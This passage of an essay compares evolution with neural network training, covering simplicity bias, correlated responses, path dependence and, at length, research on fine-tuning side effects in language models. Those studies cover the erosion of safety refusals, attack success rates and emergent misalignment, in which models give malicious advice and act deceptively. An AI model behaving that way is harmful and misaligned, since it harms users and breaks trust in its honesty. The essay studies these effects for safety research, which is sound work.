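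P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(p) − b)

P(p) is the probability that a random genotype produces phenotype p. K̃(p) is a practical estimate of the phenotype's complexity, such as its length after compression. The constants a and b depend on the map from genotypes to phenotypes but not on p. If a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the maximum probability about a thousandfold.

Because this is only an upper limit, a complex phenotype cannot be common but a simple one can still be rare. The bound also does not imply that a map is biased. Hamzi and Dingle note that the logistic map, although it is a simple one-line equation, shows no simplicity bias at one of its most chaotic settings.

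Johnston and colleagues tested the idea on polyominoes, flat shapes that assemble from square tiles according to rules in a simulated genome. They gave the highest fitness to any shape with 16 tiles. Of the 13,079,255 such shapes, only 17 belong to the two most symmetric classes, yet those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over in the evolutionary runs. All 16-tile shapes were equally fit, so selection can't explain why symmetric ones took over so often. Symmetric shapes need fewer distinct rules, which means that far more genomes encode them.

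Real proteins show a similar pattern. Johnston and colleagues analysed 34,287 protein complexes, each made of several protein molecules bound together, and found that the most common arrangements were simple and symmetric. The distribution closely matched that of the polyominoes, but Johnston and colleagues think this was partly due to chance. Selection might also favour symmetry in proteins, so this evidence is weaker than the polyomino result.

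RNA provides a more direct test. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* estimates that, for molecules of 100 letters, the most common shape is over 50 orders of magnitude more frequent than the least common. Johnston and colleagues compared how often shapes occur in natural RNA and in random sequences. The two sets of frequencies had a correlation of 0.71 for molecules of 30 letters and 0.92 for broad classes of shape at 100 letters. Random sampling therefore predicts the shapes of functional molecules surprisingly well, given that it ignores selection.

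They also took a model of the yeast cell cycle with 60 equations and varied its 156 parameters. The behaviour of real yeast was the simplest they found and the most common. However, they drew each parameter from between 0.25 and 2 times its real value, which may have made that behaviour more common than it would be over a wider range.

Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes affect, because variation in such traits is often abundant in every direction. Leg length and wing shape, the earlier examples, are probably such traits. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports simplicity bias in biomorphs, Richard Dawkins's computer-generated branching figures, but predicts that clear evidence will be harder to obtain from the development of real organisms than from molecules.

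### The parameter–function map

We can ask the same question about a neural network by choosing its parameters at random and recording which function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions, and the network can express almost all of them. If all the functions were equally likely, a sample of ten billion networks would almost certainly contain no repeated functions.

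Some functions appeared many times. The probability of the r-th most common function closely followed 1/(88.7r), so the most common one accounts for about 1 per cent of random networks. If the formula holds for all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though the sample could directly confirm only the first ten or so orders. All the common functions were simple, as the complexity bound predicts.

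The share of parameter space that produces a given function is an exact counterpart of phenotype frequency, the share of genotype space that produces a given phenotype. The tangent kernel, by contrast, describes how a network's outputs respond to a small step from one particular point in parameter space.

A bias towards simple functions helps a network to generalize, meaning to give correct outputs for inputs absent from its training data, if the true function is also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues quantify this with a theorem about a learner that picks at random from the functions that fit its training data, in proportion to their original probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, its expected error ε on new cases satisfies

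−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where P(U) is the probability that a random network fits all the training labels. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a P(U) of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ guarantees an error below 10 per cent. If random networks were no better than coin flips, P(U) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the guarantee would be about 50 per cent, which is useless for a choice between two labels.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this upper limit on error for networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes. For one type of network, the limit was 13.4 per cent on handwritten digits, where the actual error was 2.3 per cent, and 48.5 per cent on harder photographs, where the actual error was 32.0 per cent. The limits are loose, but they rank the tasks correctly by error.

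The theorem applies to training only if training samples the perfect fits in a similar way. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared two optimizers with an approximation to random sampling on the small network. The optimizers found individual functions about as often as random sampling would, with some scatter. The comparison excluded plain stochastic gradient descent because it failed to fit the training data perfectly, even though parameters that did so existed and the other optimizers could reach them.

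### Volume or gradient descent?

According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalize because, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more volume than those that don't. If so, drawing random parameters until some fit the data, a method known as Guess and Check, would generalize about as well as gradient descent, though it would take impossibly long for a large network.

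Experiments have given conflicting answers. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) recounts two studies. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess and Check matched gradient descent and improved as networks became wider. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that work. In their own experiments, gradient descent did better, especially in wide networks, because extra width helped only gradient descent.

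Alexander and colleagues addressed the dispute by proving results about a simpler problem, in which a learner completes a table of numbers from a few measurements. The learner writes the table as a product of several weight tables. The true table has low rank, so a few of its entries determine the rest. For example, if a two-by-two table of rank one has 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 at the bottom left, the last entry must be 6.

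In a very wide product of random weights, the entries of the table become almost independent. Random draws that match the first three entries then give no information about the fourth. For a broad class of activation functions, Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data, and that the remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. Gradient descent provably succeeds in some of these cases if it starts from very small weights. (We saw earlier that training a product from a small start tends to give a table close to rank one.)

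Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random tables is usually close to rank one, so draws that match the first three entries tend to have a fourth entry close to 6. Under stricter assumptions, Guess and Check's probability of failure falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In experiments with five-by-five tables and 15 measurements, Guess and Check got worse with width and better with depth.

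Width therefore does not guarantee that most perfect fits generalize, but the proof is weaker evidence against the volume hypothesis for images than it may seem, because the training inputs in this problem have nothing in common with the test inputs. Two photographs usually do have something in common, and a wide random network tends to give related outputs for related inputs, so labels on some photographs constrain its outputs on others.

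The two sides also ask somewhat different questions. Valle Pérez and colleagues want to explain why networks generalize at all, and they set aside differences of a few percentage points between optimizers, which can matter a great deal to a developer choosing between them. Most plausibly, the parameter–function map contributes much of the bias toward simple functions, and the optimizer adds biases of its own, whose size depends on the architecture and the starting weights.

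### Flat minima and survival of the flattest

Common phenotypes also have an advantage after they appear, because their genotypes tend to have many neighbours with the same phenotype, so fewer mutations destroy it. Schaper and Louis found that shape 2 was harder to establish at high mutation rates because its carriers produced more harmful mutants. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest".

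A phenotype that is more robust to mutation can outcompete a fitter one if mutations are common enough. For example, 90 per cent of mutations might destroy a phenotype with fitness 1.1, while only 20 per cent destroy a rival with fitness 1. If a fraction U of offspring carry a mutation and those that lose the phenotype die, the two grow by factors of 1.1(1 − 0.9U) and 1 − 0.2U. The fitter phenotype grows faster at U = 0.05, but the more robust one grows faster once U exceeds about 0.13. This effect requires both phenotypes to be present, unlike the arrival of the frequent.

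The counterpart in networks is a flat minimum, a solution near which the loss rises only slowly as the parameters change. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Wu and colleagues deliberately made a network generalize badly. Its error on new cases ranged from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and was lower at flatter minima.

But flatness depends on how the parameters are scaled. Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling them can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one without changing the function the network computes. In the earlier example of an output ab with a target of 1, the weights (1, 1) and (5, 0.2) compute the same function, but the minimum is much sharper at the second. Random noise with a variance of 0.01 in each weight raises the average loss to about 0.01 at the first and 0.125 at the second. Both settings must generalize equally well because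 they compute the same function, so this difference in flatness can't be what makes a network generalize.

Biologists can measure robustness in a natural unit, the mutation, by counting the mutations that preserve a phenotype. In training, the optimizer's step size and noise provide the unit, and they can drive a network out of sharp minima much as mutation drives a population off a narrow peak. Robustness to changes in the genotype or parameters does not imply success in new conditions in either case.

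### Exploration as the counterpart of mutation

The closest match in training to waiting for a mutation is exploration in reinforcement learning, where a model tries actions it does not usually take. Training can reward only what the model does, so an action it never samples is never reinforced, however large its reward would be.

If the model takes an action with probability p and each training step uses a batch of B attempts, the median wait for its first appearance is about ln 2/(Bp) steps. This is Schaper and Louis's formula with B in place of NLμ and p in place of φ. If p is one in a million and each batch has 1,000 attempts, the median wait is about 700 steps.

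Once the action has appeared, how fast its probability p grows depends on the training method. Let r be the action's advantage in reward over the alternative. With a learning rate of 1, plain gradient ascent on the logit (the log-odds of the action) raises p at an average rate of rp²(1 − p)², as in the earlier example of a model that refuses requests. The natural gradient, known in reinforcement learning as the natural policy gradient, raises p at a rate of rp(1 − p), the same rate at which selection raises the frequency of a variant with fitness advantage r.

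At p = 0.01, plain gradient ascent is therefore about 100 times slower. The gap narrows as the action becomes common, so the whole journey to p = 0.5 takes about 24 times as long. From one in a million, it takes about 70,000 times as long. The table gives the times for r = 1, and its last row is for supervised training, in which each example includes the right answer:

| Process | Growth rate of p | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 10⁻⁶ to 0.5 |
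|---|---|---|---|
| Selection or natural policy gradient | rp(1 − p) | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Plain gradient ascent on reward | rp²(1 − p)² | 108 | about 1,000,000 |
| Supervised training | p(1 − p)² | 5.6 | 14.8 |

The first two rows describe averages over many attempts, but most batches contain no example of a one-in-a-million action. The natural policy gradient makes better use of the action when it appears, without making it appear sooner.

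Training differs from mutation in two ways. A new allele with a 1 per cent advantage disappears by chance about 98 times in 100, but rewarding an action always pushes the parameters towards repeating it, at least for that step. An action can also become more probable before the model has ever taken it, if training penalizes the alternatives or rewards a related action that depends on the same parameters.

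A path of small improvements helps in neural network training as it does in evolution. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. If only the complete solution earns a reward, the model finds it once in ten billion attempts. With 1,000 attempts per batch, the median wait would be about seven million batches. If getting the first step right earns a partial reward, about 100 attempts in the first batch receive one. Training can then make that step common before the model has to find the next.

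Supervised training can teach a model a rare answer without waiting for the model to produce it. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p given to the right answer, each example raises that answer's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is close to its maximum when the answer is rare. Developers can therefore use demonstrations to make a rare behaviour common enough to sample, and then use reinforcement learning to increase it further. Mutation has no equivalent, because nothing in nature provides an organism with examples of the genotype it needs.

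## Do shared parameters cause side effects as shared genes do?

Training on a demonstration makes its answer more probable by changing parameters that other answers also depend on, so those answers can change too. Selection can have the same kind of side effect, called a correlated response, in which selection on one trait changes another. Genes can produce a correlated response in two ways, but only one has a counterpart in a network.

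### Pleiotropy and linkage

In pleiotropy, a single gene affects two traits. In linkage disequilibrium, different genes affect the two traits, but their alleles occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose one gene affects only the length of a lizard's legs and another affects only its boldness. If the population descends from a recent mixture of long-legged bold lizards and short-legged timid ones, most lizards with the long-leg allele also carry the bold allele, so selection for long legs also makes the population bolder.

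Lande's equation predicts the same response in the next generation whether a given covariance comes from pleiotropy or from associations between separate genes. Over later generations, covariance due to pleiotropy persists because recombination can't separate a gene from its own effects, but recombination does break up associations between genes. Under random mating, it halves the association between genes on different chromosomes each generation, so less than a thousandth remains after ten. For close neighbours on one chromosome, it might remove only 1 per cent per generation, and the association then takes about 69 generations to halve. A breeder can tell the two sources of covariance apart by letting the animals mate at random for many generations and then measuring the genetic correlation again.

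In the formula G = JMJᵀ, J represents pleiotropy and the off-diagonal entries of M represent linkage disequilibrium. These entries are zero in plain gradient descent. Some preconditioners make them nonzero, but training has no recombination to make them decay.

Correlations in training data can look like linkage. If all the polite examples in a dataset are also long, training will make a model's answers both politer and longer. But the data put pressure on both politeness and length, so the correlation is in β, and a developer can remove it by adding short polite examples. The biological equivalent is selection that favours both traits at once.

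### Sharing without covariance

Pleiotropy does not guarantee a side effect either. Suppose two outputs depend on the same two parameters, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). A gradient step on the first output changes the parameters by (1, 1), which changes the second output by 1 − 1 = 0. Training the first output does not affect the second because the kernel entry, which is the inner product of their gradients, is zero.

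The effects of pleiotropic genes can cancel in the same way if the genes vary equally and independently, but this cancellation is easily lost. If drift removes the variation in the first gene, M has 0 and 1 on its diagonal, both traits have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −1. The population can then no longer raise both traits together, although no gene has changed its effects. In a network, an optimizer that moves the first parameter four times as far as the second changes the parameters by (4, 1), and the second output rises by 3. A developer therefore can't predict the size or direction of a side effect by counting shared parameters.

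Cancellation can also fail later in training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this failure is why harmless fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset) weakens a language model's safeguards. Training on mathematics problems, for example, often affects refusals, though we might expect a random update to leave them alone. If safe behaviour depended on ten directions in a space of a billion parameters, only about one hundred-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie in those directions.

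A two-parameter example shows the proposed mechanism. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x + cxy, and safety depends on y and is best at y = 0. Training starts at x = y = 0, where the loss slopes only along x, so the first step does not change y. As x grows, the loss develops a slope of cx along y. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about −ct²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λy², it is about λc²t⁴/8, so training for twice as long does about 16 times the damage. A kernel computed only at the start would not predict this damage, because its entry between the task and y is zero.

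Springer and colleagues prove a fourth-power law of this kind and call the damage structurally inevitable. But the law assumes that the coupling c is not zero, and they did not measure c in a language model because the calculation would take too much computation. Their experiments test other parts of the theory.

### Fly wings that reverted

A side effect can also undo the change that caused it. In *Complex constraints on allometry revealed by artificial selection on the wing*, Bolstad, Cassara and colleagues (2015) selected fruit flies to change how wing shape scales with wing size. The population had plenty of genetic variation in the slope of this relationship, and 26 generations of selection moved it to the outer range of the slopes found among 111 species. The slope had looked like a good candidate for an absolute constraint because it is nearly the same in all these species, whose lineages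 have been separate for at least 50 million years.

According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Searching for answers to a century old biological question* (2015), the experiment used 58,046 flies, and the slope returned to normal within 15 generations after the researchers stopped selecting.

Bolstad and colleagues attribute only a small part of the reversal to the decay of linkage disequilibrium. Selection builds up favourable combinations of alleles and recombination breaks them up again, which in 15 generations would remove practically all the association between genes on different chromosomes. Selection against odd wing shapes is also an unlikely cause, because other lines in the experiment had evolved even more unusual shapes and did not revert. Bolstad and colleagues suggest instead that the alleles they had favoured also affected unknown traits inside the fly. Natural selection on those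 traits would then have removed the alleles once artificial selection stopped.

This is a hypothesis, and nobody had identified the other traits. The later study *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* makes it more plausible, because it attributes selection on wing shape partly to such hidden effects. Most of that selection came through differences in male fitness. A model with selection of the measured strength reproduced the variance among species, given reasonable population sizes. But the study concerned wing shape in general, not the scaling slope.

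Natural selection continues to act on a fly's other traits after the breeder stops selecting, whereas a network's parameters stop changing when training ends. A side effect of fine-tuning therefore remains until someone trains against it, for example by resuming training on a broad mixture of data that includes the damaged behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect in language models is emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code that users had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed other harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the request gave a harmless educational reason for it, so insecure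 code alone can't be the cause.

The behaviour-level kernel suggests an explanation. If writing insecure code and giving harmful advice have similar gradients, training on the first will increase the second. Reddy and colleagues tested this with 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. They collected harmful answers from a misaligned Qwen model and a misaligned Mistral model, then scored each code example by how closely its gradient resembled those of the answers. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score does not distinguish them.

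| Model that computes the gradients | Source of harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

The high AUC of 0.865 comes from a model that had already become misaligned. To predict the misalignment, a developer would have needed gradients from before fine-tuning. For Mistral, these gave an AUC of 0.431, so secure code was slightly closer to the harmful answers than insecure code was. With this many examples, chance would typically shift an AUC by only about 0.005, so the early scores for Mistral and Qwen both differ from 0.5, but in opposite directions. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship appears only once the model is misaligned. Fine-tuning may have created it, for instance by making the same internal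 features responsible for both behaviours.

This is still a weak test of the kernel. The scores use only the last four blocks of each network and ignore the optimizer's preconditioner. They also compare the code only with harmful answers, but training on one text often makes many others more probable. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a harmful answer by 0.3 and that of a harmless answer to the same question by 0.5. The harmful answer becomes less likely relative to the harmless one, even though both kernel entries are positive. A better score would use the difference between the two answers' gradients.

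### Forecasts from before training

Reddy and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which He and colleagues searched ordinary fine-tuning data for harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers more than those of refusals. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 of these examples, over 70 per cent of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 13 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

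Springer and colleagues partly tested this method. They fine-tuned two small models and had another language model rate the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests, from 1 to 5. When they trained all the weights of a Llama model, 100 examples chosen by gradient produced a rating of 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random examples from the same dataset. For a Qwen model, the ratings were 3.68 and 2.92. When they instead trained low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model, the chosen examples produced more harmful answers than the random ones in Qwen but not in Llama, where the ratings were 1.18 and 1.31.

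Reddy and colleagues used gradients to reduce the damage fine-tuning does to safety. From a set of 939,343 fine-tuning examples, they removed the 20 per cent whose gradients were closest to those of unsafe answers. They computed these gradients in a small Qwen model before any of this training. When they fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on the remaining examples, an automated attack succeeded in 37 per cent of cases, down from 47.7 per cent with the full dataset. When a language model chose the examples to remove by reading them, the rate was 47.3 per cent. Llama and Olmo models also improved, although removing 40 per cent of the data cancelled the gain for Llama.

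These are real forecasts, since the researchers chose the examples before training. But they predict how readily a model complies with harmful requests, while emergent misalignment involves harmful answers to innocent questions. Compliance may be easier to predict. Reddy and colleagues tentatively suggest that examples with direct answers, whatever their length, reinforce a tendency to comply immediately, which could carry over to harmful requests.

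Springer and colleagues propose a different measure, the overlap score, which estimates how much a change in the direction of the weight update would disturb the model's safe answers. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful data, and most of the harmless datasets scored lower. The examples chosen by gradient were an exception, since they did a lot of damage without a clearly higher score. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harm.

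The score is presented as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the final weight change, which exists only after fine-tuning. Doubling the weight change in any direction also quadruples the score, so the score may partly reflect the size of the change.

### Which questions go wrong?

Emergent misalignment affects answers to some questions more than others, and a good theory should predict which ones a model will answer badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in a model before fine-tuning. A regression on this activity could predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. But they had to fit the regression to results from other questions after fine-tuning, so a developer could not have used it to predict misalignment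 before the first run.

The more a model's activity on a test question overlapped with its activity on the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. This overlap accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in similarity in a middle layer and 26 per cent in the last layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for less than 5 per cent in either layer. All these models belonged to the Qwen family and were fine-tuned with LoRA.

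As we saw with recurrent networks, a gradient step on a layer affects its response to another input only as far as the two activities, v and v′, overlap. But overlap isn't enough, because the effect also depends on the backward signals δ and δ′, the directions in which training would change the layer's output. For one position in each text, the inner product of the two gradients is

(v · v′)(δ · δ′)

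Zhang and colleagues measured something close to the first factor. If the first factor is 0.8 and the second is −0.5, the kernel entry is −0.4, and training on one question moves the other in the opposite direction. So similar questions tend to affect each other strongly, but the answers determine whether the effect is good or bad.

Researchers can also look for the shared parts directly, as a geneticist might look for a pleiotropic gene. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, by how far each one pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five in all three copies.

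They then replaced the output of the top five heads with that of the original model, which resembles knocking out a gene. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical version, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial version and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports version. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. This is good evidence that the three side effects depend partly on the same components, although the final test used only nine prompts. The result does not show that anyone could have identified those heads before fine-tuning.

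### The persona account

A rival explanation is that fine-tuning on code with hidden flaws may make a language model more likely to write as a malicious or careless person on every subject. The model has learned to imitate many sorts of people, and such a person might write that kind of code. This explanation fits the educational control well, because someone who supplies insecure code for a lesson need not be malicious. Reddy and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found internal features of a "misaligned persona" that predict emergent misalignment and can be used to control it.

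Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They took user questions about health, careers and car maintenance and paired them with either incorrect advice or answers from a model instructed to be evil. Training on the evil answers caused strong misalignment in other subjects, while training on the incorrect advice caused almost none. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell after training on the incorrect advice but hardly changed after training on the evil answers. Corrupted knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for the misalignment.

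The comparison is less decisive between the persona and gradient explanations. Evil answers contain open malice, so their gradients should be closer to those of other malicious answers, and the kernel would also predict a stronger effect. Su and colleagues may have found almost no misalignment after incorrect advice partly because they counted only answers that showed clear intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Haseeb and Tahir, who used a different definition and different data, found misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of unrelated prompts after training on harmful advice.

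The kernel and persona accounts may describe the same thing. If many behaviours depend on one internal feature for malice, their gradients will have large inner products, and the kernel will be close to rank one. The persona account adds a guess about which behaviours belong together, which a developer can make by reading the data and asking who would write it. If such guesses predicted side effects as accurately as measured gradients do, the kernel would have little practical use as a warning, even if it correctly described the mechanism.

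### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but doubt some conclusions others have drawn from it. They trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

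Like the dataset of long polite answers, the safe dataset trained two traits at once, harmlessness and length. This weakens claims about how easily training reverses misalignment. It does not show that the original side effect is an illusion, and Rao and colleagues do not claim that it is. They also found no reliable link between misaligned behaviour and sudden turns in the path of the LoRA weights, though an earlier study had reported one. Anyone who uses gradients to explain the effect should therefore check that they are not mostly detecting differences in length or style.

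### Subliminal learning

An even stranger side effect is that one model seems able to pass a trait to another through unrelated data. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

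They also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with the same parameters. If the teacher takes a small gradient step on some loss, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs, then to first order the student's step cannot increase the teacher's loss.

The proof is short if imitation means reducing the squared difference between the outputs. Let Δ be the teacher's step, and let J be the Jacobian of the outputs that the student imitates. Those outputs have changed by JΔ in the teacher, so the student's step is ηJᵀJΔ. Its inner product with Δ is

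ηΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. Since Δ points in the direction in which the teacher's loss falls fastest, the student's step lowers that loss or leaves it level.

The result is easier to understand through a single kernel entry, k, between liking cats and choosing a certain number. Training the teacher to like cats changes its tendency to choose the number in proportion to k. Training the student to copy that change then changes the student's liking for cats in proportion to k², which is never negative. A student that starts from different parameters has a different entry, k′, so its liking for cats changes in proportion to kk′, which can be negative.

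Animal breeding would work similarly. Suppose two breeders start with samples of the same population. The first selects for boldness, and leg length changes as a correlated response. The second selects only to match the first breeder's leg lengths. Boldness in the second population will tend to change in the same direction as in the first, whether the genetic covariance between the traits is positive or negative, provided the two populations have the same genetic covariance matrix, G.

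The theorem does not specify how large the effect is, and many experiments do not meet its conditions. For example, a teacher that has only been instructed to love cats has taken no gradient step, so the theorem applies only as far as the instruction changes the teacher's outputs in the way a small step would.

### An artefact of adapters?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect in open models depends heavily on the training method. LoRA adds a product BA to a frozen table of weights. Its rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22 per cent at rank 256.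 For cats, the effect was strongest at rank 8. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The kernel offers a partial explanation. A standard adapter starts with B at zero and A random, so the first step changes only B. The kernel then compares Av with Av′ instead of v with v′, and A compresses thousands of activity values into r numbers. Two activity patterns with a cosine of zero typically have a cosine of about 1/√r in size after random compression, which is 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.06 at rank 256. Small adapters may therefore create side effects between inputs that full training would keep separate. This could explain why the effect declines at high ranks, but not why it is weak at the lowest ranks, where the adapter may be too small to learn the pattern in the numbers.

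The effect also depends on context. Nief and colleagues usually trained the student with Qwen's default opening instruction, which contains the model's name. When they left it out of the test, the wolf preference at rank 32 dropped from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the cat and eagle preferences.

These results make subliminal learning look like an unreliable way to transmit a trait, but they do not contradict the theorem, which allows the effect to be too small to detect. They also do not explain why Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models using the company's fine-tuning service. OpenAI has not published how that service trains models. Adapters also cannot explain side effects in general, since Springer and colleagues found large increases in harmfulness when they trained all the weights.

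### Transfer to related traits

If traits share parameters, a student should also acquire traits related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured this with tables of 30 traits, such as colours or animals. Each entry gives the average change in the log-probability of one answer after training on data from a teacher with a particular trait. These tables are the closest thing in this literature to a table of correlated responses.

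The gains clustered among related traits. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's own trait gained the most in the other 222, about seven times the 30 cases expected by chance with 30 traits.

Zhao and Zhong also tried to predict the table without training a student. They measured how the instruction to prefer a trait changed the teacher's internal activity, then added a fraction of that change to the untrained student's activity. Across 12 settings, the resulting shifts in the student's answers correlated with the later effects of training at 0.35 to 0.81. A measure based on the model's associations between particular numbers and traits did much worse, at −0.13 to 0.44.

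This forecast is better than the one early gradient scores gave for emergent misalignment. But all the students used rank-8 LoRA, which may exaggerate the side effects. Some of the correlation could also come from the obvious groups, since any method that treats green and emerald as similar would predict part of the table correctly. The successful measure used activity rather than gradients, so it supports the idea of shared internal structure but doesn't directly test the kernel.

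### What would show that a kernel predicts side effects?

A correctly calculated kernel must predict the changes after one tiny training step, because the prediction follows from calculus when the step is that small. An accurate prediction there confirms only that the software calculates the kernel correctly. It is an open question whether a kernel measured at the start still predicts the changes after the hundreds or thousands of steps in a typical fine-tuning run.

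To test this, researchers could choose ten datasets and fifty behaviours, and publish their predictions of how each dataset will change each behaviour before training. They would need only sixty gradients, one for each dataset and each behaviour, to compute all 500 kernel entries. The calculation should include the optimizer's preconditioner and any adapter, and should measure each behaviour as a contrast between two answers to the same question. The datasets should include insecure code both with and without an educational request, because the same code has different side effects in the two cases. Good and bad answers should have matching lengths.

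The kernel's predictions would have to beat simpler ones. Harmful behaviours tend to increase together, so someone who always predicts that they will all increase will often be right. Subtracting the average effect of each dataset and the average change in each behaviour, as Zhao and Zhong did with their traits, would remove this advantage. The kernel should then predict the remaining differences better than text similarity does, and better than people who read the data and guess what sort of person would write it.

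Testing the model at several points during training would help explain a failure. If the predictions hold after ten steps but not after a thousand, the kernel has probably changed, and recalculating it as training proceeds should help. If they already fail after ten steps, the researchers have probably left out something important, such as momentum.

An intervention would be more convincing than accurate predictions, which could result from a common cause. Researchers could remove from each training step the component that the kernel links to a side effect, and compare the result with removing an equally large component in a random direction. If the kernel's prediction is correct, only the first removal should reduce the side effect. Springer and colleagues' argument about curvature implies that this will eventually stop working if researchers calculate the component only once, at the start.

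## How far does past history decide what is learned next?

A kernel calculated at the start of fine-tuning goes out of date because each training step changes the network. What the network learns next therefore depends partly on what it has already learned. Similarly, how a population evolves next depends partly on its present variation, which past selection has shaped. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on the starting point, the order of events or chance, even when the final target is fixed.

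### Order matters even in a linear model

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, that both start at 0. One task requires x = 1 and another requires x + y = 0. Training on either task moves the parameters by the smallest amount that satisfies it, as gradient descent does in a linear model. If the task x = 1 comes first, the parameters move to (1, 0), and the other task then moves them to (0.5, −0.5). In the reverse order, the parameters already satisfy x + y = 0, so they stay at (0, 0) until the task x = 1 moves them to (1, 0). Training on both tasks together gives (1, −1), the only point that satisfies both.

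The same tasks and starting point therefore lead to three different endpoints, without any randomness. When the tasks are learned one after the other, the later one partly undoes the earlier one because their gradients, (1, 0) and (1, 1), overlap, with an inner product of 1. If the second task required y = −1 instead, the inner product would be zero and either order would give (1, −1).

Repeating the tasks removes the effect of their order. If training keeps alternating between the two original tasks, each full round halves the distance to (1, −1), and ten rounds leave about a thousandth of it. We should therefore expect order to matter less within pretraining, which mixes many kinds of text throughout, than between pretraining and fine-tuning, because fine-tuning repeats little of the pretraining text.

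The starting point matters only if the tasks leave something undetermined. Training on both tasks together reaches (1, −1) from any starting point, but training on x = 1 alone leaves y at its starting value. Chance often determines the order of training, as when a program shuffles the examples. In a population, chance also affects which mutations occur and survive. The order of mutations can matter because of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

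### Replaying evolution in bacteria

In *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Travisano, Mongold and colleagues measured these influences separately in the bacterium *E. coli*. They started with 12 populations that had evolved from a shared ancestor on glucose for 2,000 generations. They used one bacterium from each to found three new populations, then let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

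In this design, the change in the overall average measures adaptation. Populations with the same founder began genetically identical, so the differences that arise between them measure chance. Any further differences between the 12 groups measure history.

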